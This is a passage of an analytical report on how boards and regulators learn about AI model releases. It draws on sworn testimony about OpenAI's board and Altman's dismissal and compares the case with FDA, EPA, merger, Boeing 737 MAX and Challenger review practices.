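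According to Toner's deposition, the board saw a demonstration of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, more than six months before its public release. She thought the demonstration had led another director, Adam D'Angelo, to take his responsibilities more seriously. But the outside directors got no advance notice of ChatGPT, which launched with a weaker model. It isn't known whether they would have asked for any changes to it if they had been told in time.

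### Three features and one approval

That winter Altman told the board that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises this account from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey.

The sworn evidence is limited. A lawyer asked McCauley whether Altman's "representation" that the committee had approved all three enhancements was one of the incidents behind the dismissal. She replied, "Yes, that was a factor." Her answer confirms that the directors held the statement against Altman, but the lawyer didn't ask her in that exchange how many features the committee had approved or how she knew.

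The approvals might have been missing because the committee had rejected two features as unsafe, or because it had not finished reviewing them. Altman might have misread a list, or expected the remaining approvals within days. A director would respond differently in each case, and would need the committee's own record to know which applied. The record would need to show what the committee had approved, what it had refused, what was still pending, and any conditions it had set.

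With that record, the directors wouldn't have had to rely on Altman's memory or honesty. They depended on a summary from Altman, whose decisions they were supposed to check, and it was apparently wrong on a point that a single page could have settled.

### The test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice.

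The directors found out by accident when an employee took McCauley aside as she was leaving a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. The New Yorker article, in a passage quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, reports that Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the breach "just was kind of completely ignored".

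In evidence since given in the Musk case, McCauley confirmed that Altman's failure to disclose the test was a factor in his dismissal, and Campbell described the test at the trial as a release made before the committee's evaluation. The evidence that the review came too late is fairly strong, because a director and an employee, both under oath, and a named former researcher all describe the same lapse, but there is weaker evidence about what Altman knew and when.

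Campbell also said that the model did not present a huge risk, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She worried about the precedent, because OpenAI would need people to follow its safety procedures reliably once its models became more powerful.

If a company tells its board only about dangerous releases, somebody must first judge which releases are dangerous. In India, the release went ahead without the review that was supposed to do this. A skipped review is much easier to recognise than a dangerous model, so the company could report every skipped review to the directors, with a note on why staff thought the risk was low.

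The India case also shows how a partner can bring a model to the public ahead of the developer's schedule. In the example release, partners get the model on day 40. If one of them offered it to customers on day 45, the directors might still think that public use was 25 days away. To prevent this, the directors would need to know what each partner may do with the model, and someone at the developer would need to check.

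### The exemption for GPT-4 Turbo

By the autumn of 2023, OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 Turbo. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had determined that a new model did not have to go through the Deployment Safety Board. McCauley's deposition identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Murati answered "No" when asked whether Altman was telling the truth.

Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) quotes her as confirming that Kwon's and Altman's statements "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the committee.

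If she is right, the safety check worked. A senior executive doubted what she had heard, asked the person who would know, and sent the model for review. The allegation is that Altman gave her a false reason to skip the review, not that the model went without one.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, blurred this difference. He asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to Piedmont Exedra. Schizer was a paid expert for Musk, and one of the facts he was asked to assume conflicts with Murati's testimony.

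*Sam Altman had a bad day in court* describes the alleged exemption as applying to a launch in India. But in McCauley's deposition, the exemption and the Indian test are separate incidents, and the test took place the year before.

#### One witness behind several accounts

The Turbo story appears in Murati's testimony, Sutskever's memo to the directors, McCauley's deposition and a good deal of journalism. Much of this originated with Murati, so the accounts are not all independent.

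Sutskever's 52-page memo had a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", where DSB stands for the committee. *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records OpenAI's lawyer questioning him about it in October 2025. He said that all the screenshots in that section came from Murati, that he had not spoken to Kwon, and that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the committee. McCauley said that the directors "saw screenshots to that effect".

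Murati's evidence is still valuable because she took part in the conversations and testified under oath. She also criticised how the directors dismissed Altman and said she had wanted him to stay, so she wasn't simply taking Musk's side. But her account of Kwon's view is secondhand. A written opinion from the legal department would have let the directors establish whether Altman had contradicted the lawyers, misunderstood them or heard something different from another lawyer.

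Sutskever drew a similar conclusion. He had thought he knew whether Altman supported the review, but in hindsight he realised he knew it only second-hand. He called such knowledge "an invitation for further investigation", but he couldn't recall the directors discussing whether to interview the people named in his memo.

### How the directors used what they knew

Sutskever sent his memo only to the three outside directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for supporting screenshots. Sutskever used a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he left Altman out because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions about his conduct "disappear". The directors therefore got their most important information about the chief executive through a private channel designed to leave little trace.

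On 16 November 2023 the four of them signed a document ending Altman's employment. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. McCauley's deposition lists six incidents that contributed to the decision, four of which are the releases and reviews described above. The other two are Altman's alleged delay in adding an AI safety expert to the board and his alleged misreporting of McCauley's opinion about whether Toner should leave it.

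Toner also testified that the board had not known Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund, although he sat on the board as a supposedly independent director with no financial interest in the company. His ownership of the fund affected how the directors could interpret his reports about models, because they had assumed he gained nothing from the company's commercial success.

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out. More than 750 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that the first signature on their letter was Murati's. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

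The letter is poor evidence of what employees thought of Altman's candour, because Campbell and Sutskever both acted for reasons unrelated to whether he had misled the directors. Campbell testified that she signed it because she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Sutskever changed sides because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed" without Altman.

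The directors struggled partly because they could not, or would not, show their evidence. Murati pressed them for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Toner complained that Murati seemed unwilling to tell her own team how much her conversations with the directors had influenced them. Both complaints may be fair. The directors had relied on confidential help from a colleague who then didn't defend their decision, and they had few official records to use instead.

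Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced in board matters. They could have prepared better by interviewing Kwon and others and getting copies of the safety committee's decisions. Directors can use a confidential tip to decide what to investigate, but they need evidence they can cite if they want employees and investors to accept a drastic decision.

### What the outside review found

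After Altman's return, two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. OpenAI's summary of the investigation, published in March 2024, attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust between him and the old board, not to concerns about product safety or security. It also concluded that his conduct had not required his removal.

This conflicts less with the directors' testimony than it sounds. Nobody in the trial evidence described above claimed that ChatGPT, the Indian test or GPT-4 Turbo had caused a disaster. The directors complained that they couldn't rely on what Altman told them, including about safety reviews, and it is reasonable to call that a breakdown in trust.

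The review carries less weight because OpenAI never released a full report for outsiders to read. Altman told The New Yorker that he believed all the directors who joined after his return had received oral briefings on the findings. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Zilis testified that she was troubled that the firm had failed to tell the public what had really happened.

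Former directors also disagree about the people in charge. McCauley worried that Taylor was too close to Altman to be impartial, while Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt either man's independence. A later director would have needed the investigators' written findings on each incident to know whether OpenAI had fixed its reporting problem, but it is unclear whether any exist.

### What the verdict decided

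On 18 May 2026, a nine-member jury deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman too late. He had accused them of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly when they built a commercial business on a non-profit. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

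The verdict therefore settled when Musk should have sued but not whether Altman had misled the directors. Even a verdict for Musk might have left the four events unresolved, since the jury could have decided the charity claims without determining what Kwon said about GPT-4 Turbo.

Altman's lawyers had good reasons to challenge the testimony, and he denied the broader accusation in person. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Zico Kolter, a professor who joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, testified that about 200 people there worked on safety and that, in his experience, the company had not put profit ahead of safety. Kolter joined after the four events, so his testimony is about whether OpenAI has done better since.

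### The rush to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that the company had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date its leaders had chosen. Employees received invitations to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper.

The Post's sources were anonymous, so this is weaker evidence than sworn testimony. But a member of the testing team also told the paper that the schedule had been tight, although there had been enough time to finish the tests. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

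Unlike the Indian test, this review took place before the release. A board that asked only whether the model had been tested would truthfully have been told yes. The directors would have learned more from a list of dates showing when the testers got the final model, when they finished, when the committee read the results, and when management set the launch date. If management had already planned the party, the directors could have asked what result would have made it cancel.

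If the developer in the example release finished its model late and gave testers the final version on day 63, a seven-day test would end on the day of the public launch. Staff might still complete every test on the list, but they would have no time to investigate an odd result, repeat a test or repair a safeguard.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to assess its models, compared with several months in the past. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. More efficient tests could still miss such capabilities, because an automated test can quickly repeat a known check but may not find an ability that nobody thought to look for. To judge the shorter schedule, an overseer would need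 to know which tests OpenAI had automated and which it had dropped.

### Documents that could have closed the gaps

In all five cases, the useful document would have been short, and most of its contents would already have existed somewhere in the company.

| Case | What the directors could have received | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Notice of the launch, its date and who could use it | Management, sent to every outside director |
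| GPT-4 enhancements | A list of approvals, refusals and pending reviews | The safety committee |
| Test in India | A report that a partner had released a model before review | The safety committee or the staff who found out |
| GPT-4 Turbo | The legal department's opinion in writing | The lawyers, with a copy to the safety committee |
| GPT-4o | The dates of the tests, the review and the launch decision | The testing team |

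Only the first of these could sensibly come from management alone. In the others, the chief executive or another leader had an interest in the answer, and a colleague had better information. If that colleague could report directly to the directors, two people would have to give the same wrong account before the directors were misled, though a determined executive could still put pressure on staff.

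More documents alone would not have been enough. Toner said in 2024 that Altman could always give an innocent explanation for any one incident, and that the directors lost faith in him only after years of such incidents. A director who saw one missing approval might reasonably have let it go. With a running record of late notices, skipped reviews and corrected statements, the directors could have seen earlier whether there was a pattern.

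### How far one company's history can go

These cases show how information can fail to reach an overseer. Management may think a launch too small to mention. A summary may be wrong, a partner may act first, and a legal opinion may change as one person passes it to another. Employees may know about a problem for months before one of them happens to meet a director.

These reports can't establish how often such failures happen. Four failures would mean that the board was almost useless if there had been five releases, but would suggest a system that usually worked if there had been a hundred. Nobody has published a count of how often OpenAI's directors received accurate information in time. The early demonstration of GPT-4 was one such occasion, and it became public only because Toner mentioned it while explaining something else.

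The selection of evidence is also lopsided. Musk's lawyers had reason to look for incidents that made Altman seem untrustworthy, but not to collect uneventful briefings. Watchdogs and journalists have since reused the same material. Nolan (2025) reports in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that "The OpenAI Files", a report by two non-profit groups, drew on legal documents, media coverage and insiders' accounts. Such collections are useful for finding incidents, but an incident that appears in several of them may still rest on one witness's account.

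The public record may also leave out some incidents. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing their vested shares if they broke an agreement not to criticise the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that the clause should not have existed. Even so, former employees with much of their wealth in those shares had a strong reason to keep quiet.

OpenAI's record can't be used to rank it against other developers. It became public because the company's founders fell out, one of them was rich enough to pay for years of litigation, and a court opened the files. Directors' launch briefings at Anthropic, Google and Meta have not been examined in this way, so the lack of similar stories about those companies is weak evidence that their boards are better informed. The record is also old by industry standards. OpenAI has since given a board committee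 the power to halt releases, and there is no comparable sworn evidence about what that committee hears before a launch. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack may produce some if it reaches trial.

McCauley told the court that the failures at OpenAI were a reason for stronger government regulation, because leaving such decisions to one chief executive was "very suboptimal". Her experience supports the view that formal power over a company is not enough. A regulator would also need its own source of information. A regulator that relied on Altman's briefings in 2022 would have heard about three approved features but not about India.

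## How other regulated products are reviewed before release

American law has long dealt with companies that know more about a product than the officials who must judge it. Makers of drugs, medical devices, chemicals and aircraft must send the government a file before they go ahead, and so must companies planning large mergers. These rules answer questions that AI laws often leave open, such as whether a company can proceed if the agency never replies.

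### Five sets of rules

A drug company applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) twice, first to test a new drug on people and later to sell it. The first application includes the company's animal studies, manufacturing details and trial plan. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), it takes effect after 30 days unless the FDA imposes a "clinical hold". Researchers can't give anyone the drug until the application is in effect, according to FindLaw's *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug*, a more recent copy of the rule. The company can't sell the drug until the FDA approves the second application. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the agency aims to finish a standard review about a year after the company applies.

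Many medical devices of moderate risk go through "premarket notification", which despite its name is in effect a form of approval. The maker must notify the FDA at least 90 days before sale, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Premarket Notification Procedures* (2015), and can't sell the device until the FDA sends a letter clearing it, according to FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)*. The FDA mainly checks whether the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Institute of Medicine's *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (2010) explains that a device with new technology can pass if its intended use is the same and the maker's evidence raises no new questions of safety and effectiveness.

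Anyone who wants to make or import a new chemical must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days beforehand. The same applies to some new uses of existing chemicals. The EPA's *Regulatory Determinations made under Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act* lists five possible findings. A company can start without restrictions only if the EPA finds that the chemical is unlikely to present an unreasonable risk. If the agency doesn't have enough information to judge, it must limit or ban the chemical as far as necessary to protect against such a risk.

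Companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, which enforce competition law. The companies must then wait, usually for 30 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026) explains that the agencies can send a "second request" for information, which usually extends the wait until 30 days after the companies have substantially complied. The government has to go to court to block the merger.

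An aircraft maker needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) confirming that the design meets safety standards. The maker must wait for the certificate however long the FAA's review takes.

| Product | What triggers the filing | What the company hands over | How long it waits | If the agency is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trial | First use of a new drug in people | Animal studies, manufacturing details, trial plan | 30 days | The trial can start |
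| Drug sale | Plan to sell the drug | Full trial reports, including data on individual patients | About a year for a standard review | No sale |
| Medical device | First sale or a significant change | Comparison with an existing device, test data | At least 90 days, and until the FDA clears it | No sale |
| New chemical | First manufacture or import, or a significant new use | Identity, uses, volume, and any health and environmental data it has | 90 days, plus an extension of up to 90 | No manufacture |
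| Large merger | A deal above the size threshold | A standard form and some internal documents | Usually 30 days, longer after a second request | The deal can close |
| Aircraft | A new design or major change | Design data, test results, safety assessments | Until the FAA is satisfied | No certificate |

Most of these companies must also report changes and bad news, and they face penalties if they leave things out.

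| Product | Changes and adverse findings | Penalties for omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Drug trial | Unexpected deaths and life-threatening reactions within 7 days, other serious reactions within 15; changes to the trial plan in advance | A halt to the trial, or prosecution |
| Drug sale | A safety update four months after applying; serious unexpected reactions within 15 days once on sale | Refusal or loss of approval, or prosecution |
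| Medical device | A new notice for a significant change; deaths and serious injuries within 30 days | Seizure of devices, fines or prosecution |
| New chemical | Important new data within 10 days during the review; later evidence of substantial risk immediately | Daily fines, or prosecution for knowing violations |
| Large merger | A new filing if the deal hasn't closed within a year; no general duty to report later harm | Daily fines |
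| Aircraft | FAA approval for design changes; certain failures within 24 hours | Fines, loss of the certificate or prosecution |

### What silence means

When a company may proceed unless the agency objects, the agency has to find any problem before the deadline. The FDA designed clinical holds for a process that "gives reviewers little time" (*New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*). A short review is tolerable in a drug trial because the first patients are few, have consented, and are under medical supervision. A partner preview of an AI model could work similarly if the partners were few and reported problems within days, but a public launch is harder to compare to a trial.

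Antitrust agencies that don't object to a merger before it closes can still challenge it afterward, but they rarely do. Supporters of the merger notification law compared undoing a merger to unscrambling an omelette. Recalling published model weights would be similarly difficult.

Under the 2011 U.S. Code, a chemical company that had given the EPA 90 days' notice could normally start production unless the agency intervened. Congress replaced this notice system with an approval system in 2016. Under the current Code, a company can't start until the EPA has made a finding. If the agency misses its deadline, it generally has to refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait. The refund gives the EPA only a weak reason to hurry. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the EPA typically finished fewer than 10% of these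 reviews within 90 days.

In the example release, a 30-day rule like the one for drug trials would let the developer file on day 10, when it has automated test results for the finished model, and start the partner preview on day 40 as planned. Under a 90-day rule, filing on day 10 would delay the preview until day 100. Filing on day −50 would keep the preview on day 40, but the file would describe a model that was still in training.

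If officials made a second request for information on day 35 and the developer took 20 days to answer, a further 30-day wait would move the preview to day 85. The developer would therefore have a strong reason to answer quickly, or to include the material in its first file.

### Choosing which releases to examine

About 92% of deals reported to merger officials draw no investigation or further request. The reporting form is meant to help officials decide quickly whether they need more information, according to FTC (2026).

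The same approach could work for AI. In the earlier worked example, reviewing every release caused more loss than it prevented when only 1% of models had a serious flaw. Among 100 such releases, one on average would be flawed, and reviewing them all would cause 1,000 units of loss through delay and prevent 600. Suppose officials used short notices to pick out the eight riskiest releases, with a 50% chance of including the flawed model. Reviewing those eight would cause 80 units of loss and prevent 300 on average. If preparing and reading each of the 100 notices added one unit of loss, the net gain would be 120. Officials would break even with a 30% chance of including the flawed model, compared with the 8% chance they would have if they picked eight releases at random.

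The FTC's attempt to require a more detailed merger filing shows how hard it can be to justify asking everyone for more information. Its 2024 rule raised the average time to prepare a filing from an estimated 37 hours to 68. A federal court struck the rule down in February 2026, finding that the FTC had not named one illegal merger in 46 years that the new form would have prevented. The FTC has appealed, and it says on its website that it has accepted the old form again since March. An AI regulator could prepare for a similar challenge by recording which items in a file led it to a problem, and which problems it missed for lack of information.

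### Raw data, summaries and updates

FDA reviewers can rerun a drug company's analysis because they receive data on individual patients. They can check whether the company left out unfavorable cases or chose a measure that made the drug look better. For an AI model, the equivalent would be complete records of test runs, including failed attempts and the instructions given to the model. The EU's random samples provide a small part of this. Complete records would take longer to read, and some would contain dangerous details.

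The chemicals law requires a company to submit the health and environmental data it has or controls, so a company that has done little testing has little to submit. The EPA's duty to restrict a chemical when it lacks information partly makes up for this weakness. Under an AI law without such a duty, a developer could be better off not running a test that might reveal a problem.

Merger filings must include certain studies that officers or directors used to judge the deal's effect on competition. Companies can provide these with little effort because the documents already exist, and officials can compare what the company tells them with what it told its own leaders. In 1999 a fund run by the investment firm Blackstone paid $2.785 million for leaving out one such document, and the partner who had certified the filing paid $50,000. An AI regulator could ask for the papers that a developer's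 safety committee and board received before a launch.

Device makers must also notify the FDA again if they significantly change a device, and the EPA can require notice for a new use of an existing chemical. When deciding which uses require notice, the EPA considers how much they would increase people's exposure to the chemical. A similar rule for AI might have covered the launch of ChatGPT.

The chemicals law has lighter requirements for some small-scale releases. A company can ask to sell a chemical on a test market without the full notice, but it must show that doing so won't present an unreasonable risk. The EPA also has an exemption for low volumes, but its *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations under the Toxic Substances Control Act* closes that exemption to chemicals that are toxic and persist in the environment, because even a small quantity can do lasting harm. Likewise, limiting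 a model preview to a few partners doesn't make it safe if one of them could leak the weights.

Regulators can publish some information about a product and keep the rest secret. The EPA must publish a chemical's general class and intended uses within five working days of receiving a notice about it, which usually lets the company keep the exact formula secret. The US government could publish a similarly brief description of each AI model it reviews without revealing the test questions.

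### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA must certify an aircraft before it can enter airline service, which gives the agency more power over a launch than most AI overseers have. It certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 even though some of its staff didn't know how the plane's new flight-control software worked. Two fatal crashes followed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. Boeing then faced a criminal case over what it had told the FAA, as well as a shareholder suit about what its directors had been told.

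#### What the software did

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff, explains that Boeing put larger engines on an existing design that sat low to the ground. Boeing had to mount them higher and further forward, which tended to push the plane's nose up in some manoeuvres.

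To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, this software pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing on the tail. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights that crashed, false sensor readings led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots fought to raise it.

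In the original design, MCAS could act only during a sharp, high-speed turn that pilots fly in certification tests but not on normal passenger flights. After test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS in March 2016 to nearly the whole speed range, including the speeds around take-off and landing. Boeing also raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

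#### Who was not told

Separate groups in the FAA decided whether the aircraft met safety standards and how much training its pilots needed. The Aircraft Evaluation Group made the training decision, which was worth a great deal to Boeing. Pilots who already flew the older 737 could complete "Level B" training on a tablet in a few hours. "Level D" training would have required a full-flight simulator, at much greater cost to Boeing's customers.

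In June 2015 Boeing told the FAA's training group that MCAS could act only in high-speed turns, according to the statement of facts Boeing accepted in its 2021 settlement with the Department of Justice. Boeing later expanded the conditions in which MCAS could act and told some FAA airworthiness staff, but not the training group. In August 2016 the group, still unaware of the change, provisionally chose Level B pilot training.

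An FAA official also agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual without knowing that Boeing had redesigned the system. Boeing's leaders approved the wider version of MCAS on the morning of 30 March 2016. About three hours later, the company's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the official for permission to remove MCAS from the manual. The House committee couldn't establish whether Forkner knew about the redesign at the time.

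Accounts of who knew what inside the FAA differ slightly. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) reports an inspector general's finding that flight-test staff knew about the changes, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not. This is compatible with the Justice Department's account if the airworthiness staff Boeing told were mainly flight testers. Boeing maintains that it told the FAA about the expansion many times. But an international review found that the company hadn't added the expansion to its certification plans, so an engineer who relied on those plans would have read about the old version.

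In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeatedly cited this result in internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but it never told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to.

#### Who did the checking

By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of its 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing, whose employees then did the checking on the agency's behalf. Delegation gives a regulator expertise it may lack, but these employees still worked for Boeing. In 2013 Boeing staff worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA approved this approach.

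The description was technically accurate, but it drew attention away from MCAS, even though Boeing told the FAA in some documents that the system was new. FAA staff wrote 88 papers on particular issues with the MAX, none specifically about MCAS. A developer could mislead an overseer of an AI model in the same way by listing a major new ability as an update to an old feature.

A company can follow the certification process and still leave its regulator badly informed. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The House committee found a draft FAA review that reached a similar conclusion about compliance, despite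 the gaps in the information the agency had received.

#### The criminal case

In 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the training group. The company avoided trial by admitting the facts and agreeing to a $2.5 billion settlement. Michigan Public (2021) reported that less than 10% of the settlement was a criminal penalty and most of the rest went to airlines. Prosecutors also tried Forkner for fraud, but a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

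The Justice Department later decided that Boeing had broken the settlement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. In the department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing again accepted responsibility. It agreed to bring its total criminal penalty to $487.2 million, pay another $444.5 million to the families of those killed in the crashes, and spend at least $455 million on compliance and safety. A judge dismissed the charge that November, more than seven years after the first crash.

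In December 2020, Congress required makers of large passenger aircraft to give the FAA details of any system that can change the flight path without a command from the pilots, including how it can fail, and to report later changes to the system. Manufacturers could no longer justify withholding this information by saying that no rule required it.

An AI law could also list such items in advance, but officials would still have to share them. If government testers receive the capability results and another office approves the partners, neither may see that a model has become much more capable since the partners were chosen. The law could require the developer to report any material change to everyone who relied on the earlier description. Under such a rule, the FAA's training group would have been notified in 2016.

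### The Challenger launch

The officials who made the final decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger did not know that engineers had objected. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. They feared that cold weather would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the rockets' joints, and they didn't want to launch below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

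Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, who oversaw the boosters, challenged this advice. Thiokol's managers then met privately, overruled their engineers and faxed NASA a recommendation to launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that the officials who made the final decision did not know that Thiokol had originally recommended against launching, or that its engineers still opposed it. The commission thought these officials would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts. Thiokol's fax had gone to Marshall's managers, who did not tell the officials about the dispute.

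The engineers' evidence was also weaker than it could have been. Discussion focused on flights with damaged O-rings, which had occurred in both warm and cold weather, so reviewers could easily miss the connection with temperature. The commission also looked at the undamaged flights and found signs of heat damage to the O-rings on only four of the 21 launches at 61°F or warmer, but on every colder launch.

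Objections inside an AI developer could also stop one level below the people who decide on a launch. The file those people receive could include any written objection, the reason for overruling it, and the author's name if the author agrees. With such a file, NASA's senior officials would have known to call Thiokol's engineers, although Thiokol's managers could still have changed their minds.

### Should AI have drug-style approval?

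Andrew Tutt made an early case for reviewing algorithms as drugs are reviewed in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). Tutt thought criminal law and lawsuits would cope badly with complex algorithms, and proposed a specialist agency that could keep dangerous ones off the market until trials had shown them to be safe and effective. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, put more emphasis on the information that regulation produces in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). Drug companies run expensive trials largely because they can't sell their drugs without them, so the FDA's power to block sales produces evidence that otherwise might not exist.

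This argument is strong where the main problem is missing evidence. It is weaker where the developer has the evidence but hasn't shared it, because overseers could obtain it with less delay through a duty to disclose.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written extensively on the FDA, and Carson Ezell argue that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI poorly. The product is hard to define, many companies may contribute to it, and nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms. They don't rule out approval, and think better tests and experience with other kinds of regulation could make it more practical.

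#### Open-ended uses

A drug company seeks approval for a drug to treat a particular condition. Doctors can prescribe it for other conditions, but it still has far fewer possible uses than a general-purpose model. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model's safety depends heavily on context. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email usually has no information about whether the user plans to use it in a scam.

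A file submitted before release could describe what the model can do, who will get it, and what the safeguards prevent, even though it could not cover every use. The developer could send a new notice when any of these changes significantly. How a model will be used also matters less for some abilities. For example, if a model can break into well-defended networks by itself, officials have reason to worry before they know who will use it.

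#### Changes after release

Developers often update models after launch. If each update needed a new 90-day notice, the public would wait longer for improvements, including safety fixes. Anthropic restored Fable 5 with a new safeguard 19 days after the shutdown, but under such a rule the model would have stayed offline for months.

Under guidance the FDA finalised in December 2024, the maker of a medical device that uses AI can submit a plan that describes future changes and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. Under a similar system, a frontier developer might get advance permission to tighten a filter, but not to give the model new tools. Such plans can cover only changes that the developer can predict.

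#### Short development cycles

Anthropic released Mythos 5 nine weeks after Mythos Preview. A year-long review like the one for a new drug would span several generations of models, and companies might keep using newer ones internally while the public waited. The faster developers release models, the more of the review has to happen before a model is finished. The FAA and aircraft makers agree on certification plans early in development, and AI regulators could likewise settle in advance which tests a developer will run and what results would count as a problem.

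#### Few agreed tests

Drug regulators can rely on randomised trials, in which participants are randomly assigned to get the drug or not. AI has no test with comparable standing, and developers' tests can stop being informative within months, as many of Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview. If a regulator fixed a pass mark in law, the test might soon be outdated.

Changing a product to pass an agreed test can also create new risks. Boeing added the MCAS flight-control software so that the 737 MAX would handle properly in a certification manoeuvre, and the software contributed to two crashes. An AI developer might similarly add a safeguard that improves a model's test scores but makes it behave worse elsewhere. A file should therefore describe what the developer changed in order to pass, and include results from tests run after those changes.

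#### Agencies with little expertise

The FAA had decades of experience with aircraft and still depended heavily on Boeing. AI regulators, such as the EU's AI Office with its small safety unit, are starting with much less experience.

Regulators can still depend on the manufacturer when they test a product directly. A Senate Commerce Committee investigation found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The FAA was running these tests after the crashes to decide whether the MAX could fly again. An AI regulator runs a similar risk if it lets a developer set up the tests or suggest what a good result looks like.

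More staff would help. Drug companies' fees pay for much of the FDA's review work, and a fee on frontier releases could help pay for reviews of AI models. But drug companies negotiate review deadlines with the FDA as part of the fee system, and AI developers would probably want similar deadlines in return.

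## What studies of published documents show

Outsiders checking what AI developers disclose have to start from public documents, which several groups of researchers score against checklists. These scores don't measure what a board or regulator received in private. A developer with a thin system card may have sent the EU's AI Office a full Model Report. It's also possible for a developer to publish an excellent card without telling its directors anything. The scores are better evidence of what everyone else can learn, including state officials in California, who rely largely on public reports.

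### Three scorecards

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores how much companies disclose about their main models, from training data to use after release. The *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) grades safety practices more broadly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looks for evidence that companies kept promises they first made to the Biden administration in 2023.

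| Study | Who scored whom | Checklist | Result | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
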